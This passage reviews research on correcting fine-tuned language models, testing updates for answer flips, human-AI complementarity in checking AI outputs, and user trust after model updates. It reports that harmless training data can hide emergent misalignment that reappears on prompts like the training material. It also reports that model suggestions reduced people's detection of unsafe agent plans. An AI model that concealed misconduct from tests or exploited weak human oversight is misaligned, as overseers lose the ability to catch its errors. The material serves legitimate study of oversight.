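Researchers have adapted similar methods to stop narrow fine-tuning from causing broad misconduct. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), a KL penalty prevented a model from learning three of four versions of an artificial algebra task, all except the one that used the operators in their standard sense. Mixing in ordinary examples did not prevent this learning. Neither did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behavior so that the model is less likely to show it without being asked. On questions in Faroese, a more realistic task, none of the defenses impaired learning much.

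*Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which inoculation prompting reduced broad misconduct by 75% to 90%. The 2026 paper also found that mixing in harmless data can hide misconduct without removing it. The model behaves well on ordinary test questions but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the original training material.

Most of these methods have no published tests on large current models. Yan's and Ricci's teams used image classifiers, and *MUSCLE* used language models with at most 7 billion weights. Usama and Qadir used models with up to 72 billion weights, but the largest was from 2024. None of these four studies measured flips or side effects in a leading commercial model of 2026.

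### Checking a fix

A developer who has corrected a model needs several kinds of test. For the news correction, these could be:

- **New examples of the target error:** science articles that were not in the training data, to check that the correction works beyond its own examples.
- **Near neighbors:** sports or world news, which resembles the target but should keep its old label.
- **Unrelated abilities:** questions about medicine or law.
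- **Previously correct cases:** inputs the old model got right, compared one by one.

Rechecking cases that a model previously got right can reveal new errors that overall accuracy hides. In Usama and Qadir's medical and legal updates, accuracy outside the intended area moved by at most 1.3 points, but 7% to 13% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. Developers can also use such cases before release to limit how many correct answers a fix loses. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model to decline unanswerable questions, and uses held-out cases to control how many correct answers the model loses as a result.

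Random tests easily miss rare side effects. If a correction breaks 1 in 1,000 inputs, the chance that 500 random test inputs include none of the broken ones is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The test therefore misses the problem about 61% of the time. If the model receives a million requests a day, about 1,000 of them will fail. The test would need about 3,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

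Testing near neighbors takes fewer tests if the developer can guess where the damage lies. Suppose one in 1,000 requests is broken, and all the broken ones belong to a group that makes up 2% of requests. One in 20 inputs in that group is then broken, so 59 random tests from it give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the developer picks a group that contains no broken inputs, the tests won't reveal the damage.

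Developers who watch the results as they come in can also approve a bad update by stopping at a lucky moment. Usama and Qadir simulated updates that changed exactly 2% of the answers that should have stayed the same, which was the limit for approval. A standard test should approve such an update at most 5% of the time. When the test was recalculated after every five inputs and stopped at the first pass, it approved 33% of them. A test designed for continuous checking approved only 3.3%, and it needs 172 inputs to approve an update that changes none of those answers.

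These tests compare the old and new models' answers, so they need no reference answers, but they cannot detect changes smaller than the model's ordinary variation. Processing the same questions in different batches changed 0.7% of the unmodified Qwen model's multiple-choice answers, enough to hide a side effect that changes one answer in 1,000. In open-ended chat, changing the batches altered the substance of 11% to 21% of responses, and none of the updates Usama and Qadir tested could pass.

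## Do people working with a model catch its mistakes?

Tests before release miss some errors, which then reach the model's users. Since people and models often fail on different inputs, users should be able to catch some of these errors. A person and a model are complementary when they do better together than either does alone. This requires that they make different errors, but also that someone recognizes which of them is right on each question.

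### How much could a person and a model gain?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a test of complementarity on tasks that resemble checking an AI system, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is safe or whether a model is lying. The test has 3,957 questions from eight datasets, and 416 raters recruited online gave 35,613 judgments. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three raters, so the human results describe groups of three. The table compares these groups with Anthropic's model Sonnet.

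| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. A perfect selector, which is right whenever either source is, would reach 78.0%. In general, its advantage over the better source is

gain = the smaller of (share only people get right, share only the model gets right)

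A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either the person or the model has it, would gain 12.7 percentage points here. The gain can be tiny even when people and a model often disagree. On one set of factual questions, people were right 80.4% of the time and the small model Qwen3.5-9B 7.9% of the time. Qwen was right where people were wrong on only 1.3% of the questions, so a perfect selector could add 1.3 points at most to people's score. On transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their task, people scored 61.0% and Qwen 63.8%, and a perfect selector would gain 20 points.

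A second model would be less useful than people as a check on the first. On Shi and colleagues' held-out questions, the errors of people and a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A selector that always picked the correct answer when either side gave it would score 78.1% to 79.1% with people and one of the models, but 74.9% with the two models.

These gains are probably larger than in everyday use, because Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and rejected any dataset on which a trial model scored 70% or more. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), compared people with GPT-5-mini on a wider mix of tasks, including science questions and long texts. The model scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. Only 8.9% of the questions were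 ones that people got right and the model got wrong.

### Can confidence show whom to believe?

A real selection rule has to rely on signs such as confidence. Sonnet was right on 55% of the questions where exactly one side was right, so a rule has to pick the right side on more than 55% of those questions to beat always trusting Sonnet.

Shi and colleagues tried rules that chose the answer of whichever was more confident, the people or the model, or that turned to people when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they counted only the rule that did best on the test questions, but the results were still on average 0.3 percentage points below those of the people or the model alone, whichever did better. A developer who had to choose a rule in advance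 would presumably do worse.

The confidence scores did a poor job of distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. For people, the researchers used agreement among the three raters in place of stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.64. Recalibrating the scores brought them closer to actual accuracy overall, but did not necessarily make them better at identifying errors.

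The content of a question was no better a guide to who should answer it. The team wrote down patterns from Xu and colleagues' study, such as that people are good at recognizing emotional manipulation and models at multi-step technical reasoning, and had GPT-5.4-mini use them to choose who answered each question. The patterns came from a different collection of tasks and did not carry over. Accuracy was about one point below the model's own, a difference that chance could explain, and about 15 points below a perfect selector's.

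Xu and colleagues had tested confidence rules themselves. Combining people's answers with the model's raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

Earlier experiments also found small gains. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, reviewed these experiments, which predate today's models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) cites it as a review of studies that typically do not find complementarity.

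### Does seeing the model's answer help?

In the comparisons so far, people answered without seeing the model's output. In practice they usually see it, and Shi and colleagues tested two ways of presenting it. In one, Sonnet offered its three most likely answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in each, to discourage raters from just choosing the one it ranked highest. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

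| Accuracy of people | No help | Sonnet's three answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

People's overall accuracy hardly changed with a model's help, but they were right much less often on the questions the model got wrong. Gains on the questions it got right, of 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, offset this loss. Those gains add little when someone combines people's answers with the model's, because the model's answers to those questions are already correct. From these figures, a perfect selector choosing between Sonnet's answers and those of the people it helped would score about 72%, down from 78% with unaided people.

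The same shift could be dangerous in safety checks. Without help, people recognized 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans in one dataset. That share fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

Hiding which answer Sonnet favored did not stop raters from choosing it. When the favorite was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list found the right one 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions about emotional conversations. Picking at random from three answers would have succeeded a third of the time. Sonnet may have given more persuasive reasons for its favorite. Gemini's method also left people little to do. On questions about culture, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers in advance.

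These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Within each dataset, each condition had different participants, and some groups were small, with only 11 unassisted raters for the safety plans. Differences between the groups may therefore explain some of the drop.

The researchers also let the models they scored search the web for the factual and cultural questions, but not the models that helped people. This may be why Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy on the factual questions by 26.3 points.

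Even processing answers can create a false effect. The program that read the answers to the cultural questions at first discarded 25.8% of unassisted raters' answers because of their format, but only 0.08% of answers from raters using Gemini's method. This difference accounted for most of the method's apparent advantage on these questions until the team corrected the problem.

Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. That lead is about one question out of the 122 test questions in this group. People gained 17.4 points where the suggestions were correct and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong.

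Splitting tasks into smaller questions helped most with long texts, where accuracy rose by 25 points, but it didn't help people detect deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can misuse a model's advice even when it is informative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where a person treats the advice as independent evidence, although it rests partly on facts the person already knows.

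One of their examples is a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. But if the doctor and the model both rely on the same blood test and always agree, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who counts the model's flag as a separate finding will wrongly believe the chance is about 83%.

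For numerical estimates, the theory gives the expected squared error. It describes each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let p₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, p₁ that of the person's own evidence and p₂ that of the model's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. With T = p₀ + p₁ + p₂, a person who ignores the overlap has

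expected error = 1/T + 2λp₂/T²

The first term is what the error would be if the evidence were independent, and the second is the error the overlap adds. The person alone has an error of 1/(p₀ + p₁), and the model alone has an error of 1/(p₀ + p₂). The table shows the results when p₀ and p₁ are both 1 and the overlap is 60%. The last column is for a person who correctly allows for the overlap.

| Model's precision | Person alone | Model alone | Both, overlap ignored | Both, overlap allowed for |
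|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A weak model makes this person slightly worse, a model as good as the person helps, and a better model does best without the person. Even a weak model helps if the overlap is below 50%. In this example, the person and the model together never beat the better of the two once the overlap exceeds 75%. Someone who allows for the overlap benefits in every row.

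Amin and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they will eventually do better alone than with a person who ignores the overlap. This follows only if people never learn to correct for the overlap. They also present no data, and their theory does not cover a person who replaces their own answer with the model's, which may be closer to what Shi and colleagues' raters did.

#### When the quality of the advice is unknown

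To allow for overlap, a person has to know how reliable the model is and how its errors relate to their own. Byun and Wilder ask what happens when a person doesn't know how closely the model's predictions follow the truth. If the person did know, any new information in the predictions would help. Without that knowledge, the person can be certain of gaining something only if

shared error < model's minimum signal × share of noise in the person's predictions

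The shared error is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the model's. The minimum signal is the smallest covariance the person is willing to assume between the model's predictions and the truth. If the minimum signal is 0.5 and noise makes up 40% of the variation in the person's predictions, the shared error must stay below 0.2. For a better forecaster, with 10% noise, it must stay below 0.05. Negatively correlated errors always meet the condition, provided the model's predictions carry some signal.

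Byun and Wilder then compared real human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. When people and the model predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation between their errors was 0.216. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, it was 0.963.

The ForecastBench figure is hard to interpret. Luck in how events turn out affects both the human and model errors, as it did in Spiro's comparison of models on Metaculus. The human forecasts also had an average squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25, so something in the data or the scoring may be unusual. The modest correlation found in the experiments is more credible.

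The team also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors differ from people's, for instance by asking it to argue against its first view. The correlation became negative in only one of the cases they tested, the social science experiments, where it fell to −0.338. Combining the predictions then reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of people's predictions alone.

### When does combining help?

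One study of face recognition is more encouraging. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo had people and two models decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Together the models were right on 93.5% of the pairs. Three people judged each of the 363 pairs the models got wrong, along with a sample of 180 they got right.

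The researchers then calculated what would happen if people reviewed the pairs, starting with the ones the models were least certain about. Reviewing 10% of the pairs would correct 148 mistakes, close to half of the models' errors, and raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

This worked because many of the models' mistakes had similarity scores near the middle of the scale, so low confidence was a useful warning. People were also good at correcting false matches. Of the 126 pairs in which the models had mistaken two different people for the same person, people made the same mistake on only 4.8%. False matches matter in police work, where one led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in the United States in January 2020. People were worse at recognizing true matches and rejected about 30% of them, so having them review every pair would have been a poor use of their time.

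People did worse on pairs that both models got wrong than on pairs that only one got wrong, so accuracy rose faster when people first reviewed the pairs on which the models disagreed. Disagreement between models can show where a person's judgment is most useful.

The gain was calculated afterwards from people who never saw the models' answers. A reviewer who knows the system found a match might go along with it, as raters in Shi and colleagues' study apparently did. Hiding the system's conclusion can limit this. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on the model more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice, but their study did not test this.

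### How do visible errors change what people do?

Catching a mistake also affects whether people use the model again. Anthis and colleagues studied this in an experiment where 577 people watched an AI tool draw diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not change the hypotheses to fit the results.

| Hypothesis | Result |
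|---|---|
| More errors reduce use | Supported |
| Errors on easy tasks reduce use more than errors on hard tasks | Not supported |
| That difference is larger after several errors than after one | Not supported |
| Three errors on easy tasks reduce use at least as much as five on hard tasks | Supported |
| One error on an easy task reduces use at least as much as three on hard tasks | Not supported |

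The support for the fourth hypothesis means little. The test counted the reduction as "at least as much" if bids after easy-task errors were less than 5 cents higher than bids after hard-task errors. The average bid fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, so this margin covers most of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

The type of error did affect people's opinions in a survey. Their ratings of how useful AI is to them changed significantly more favorably after errors on hard tasks than after errors on easy ones.

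The bids also suggest that people did not simply adopt the success rate they had seen. A successful diagram earned 50 cents, so someone who cares only about the average payoff should bid 50 cents times the chance of success. The average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents correspond to chances of 54%, 48% and 42%, but the tool had succeeded in 90%, 70% and 50% of the attempts. The participants who saw the most reliable tool undervalued it most. They may have been avoiding risk or doubting the instructions they had to write themselves.

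People can also trust a model too much after learning how it works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested sentences with planted spelling and grammar mistakes. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched one that also explained how it works. The second group found the assistant easier to use, tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions and left more grammatical errors in their letters, although the researchers had expected them to catch more of the mistakes.

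The sample is small, and the results of an earlier pilot with eight people went in the opposite direction. If the result holds, knowing in general how a model works is much less useful than knowing where it fails.

### What happens to trust when the model changes?

Even people who have learned where a model fails may find that this knowledge no longer applies after an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor has no reason to check those predictions and may make worse decisions than before the update.

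To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = inputs both versions get right / inputs the old version got right

The score is 1 if there are no negative flips. In the earlier example with 400 negative flips, it is 7,600 / 8,000 = 0.95. A negative flip matters to a particular user only if it falls on an input where that user trusts the model. A developer with many users rarely knows which inputs those are, so the score counts every negative flip.

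Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with a game. Players decided whether objects of various shapes, colors and sizes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so players could not learn the task, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, which might be on every blue square, for example. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing.

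At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got a version that was right 85% of the time. Suppose the old version was wrong on 20 of 100 objects, all 20 of them blue squares, and a player had learned to accept its advice only on the other 80. The table shows what this player would earn from 100 more objects by doing the same.

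| Version | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, fails on 15 of the blue squares | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, fails on 15 other objects | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |

The two new versions are equally accurate, but with one, the player loses almost all the earnings until they notice the change. With the other, the player loses nothing and can earn up to $3.40 by learning which blue squares are now safe.

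Players whose new version added no errors did better than players who kept the old one, but those whose new version failed on different objects did worse, because they had to learn its errors again. Their performance settled once they had learned them, so the harm from an incompatible update depends partly on how long people go on using the new version.

Bansal and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every classifier, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means that the new version fails on 60% of the cases the old one got right.

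Ordinary updates are probably less disruptive, since few developers start with only 200 examples. Part of the change may also come from differences in the threshold each classifier uses to separate yes from no. AUROC, the measure of improvement, doesn't depend on that threshold. Adding a penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, a method similar to focal distillation, raised compatibility. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduced it more.

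The game made Marvin's errors unusually easy to learn, because they followed a simple rule and players saw the result of every decision at once. Users of language models seldom have either advantage. The drop in accuracy that Xu and Wu found in GPT-5.5 on medical questions is about three more wrong answers per 100. That is too few for someone to notice from their own questions, even if they learned the correct answer each time.
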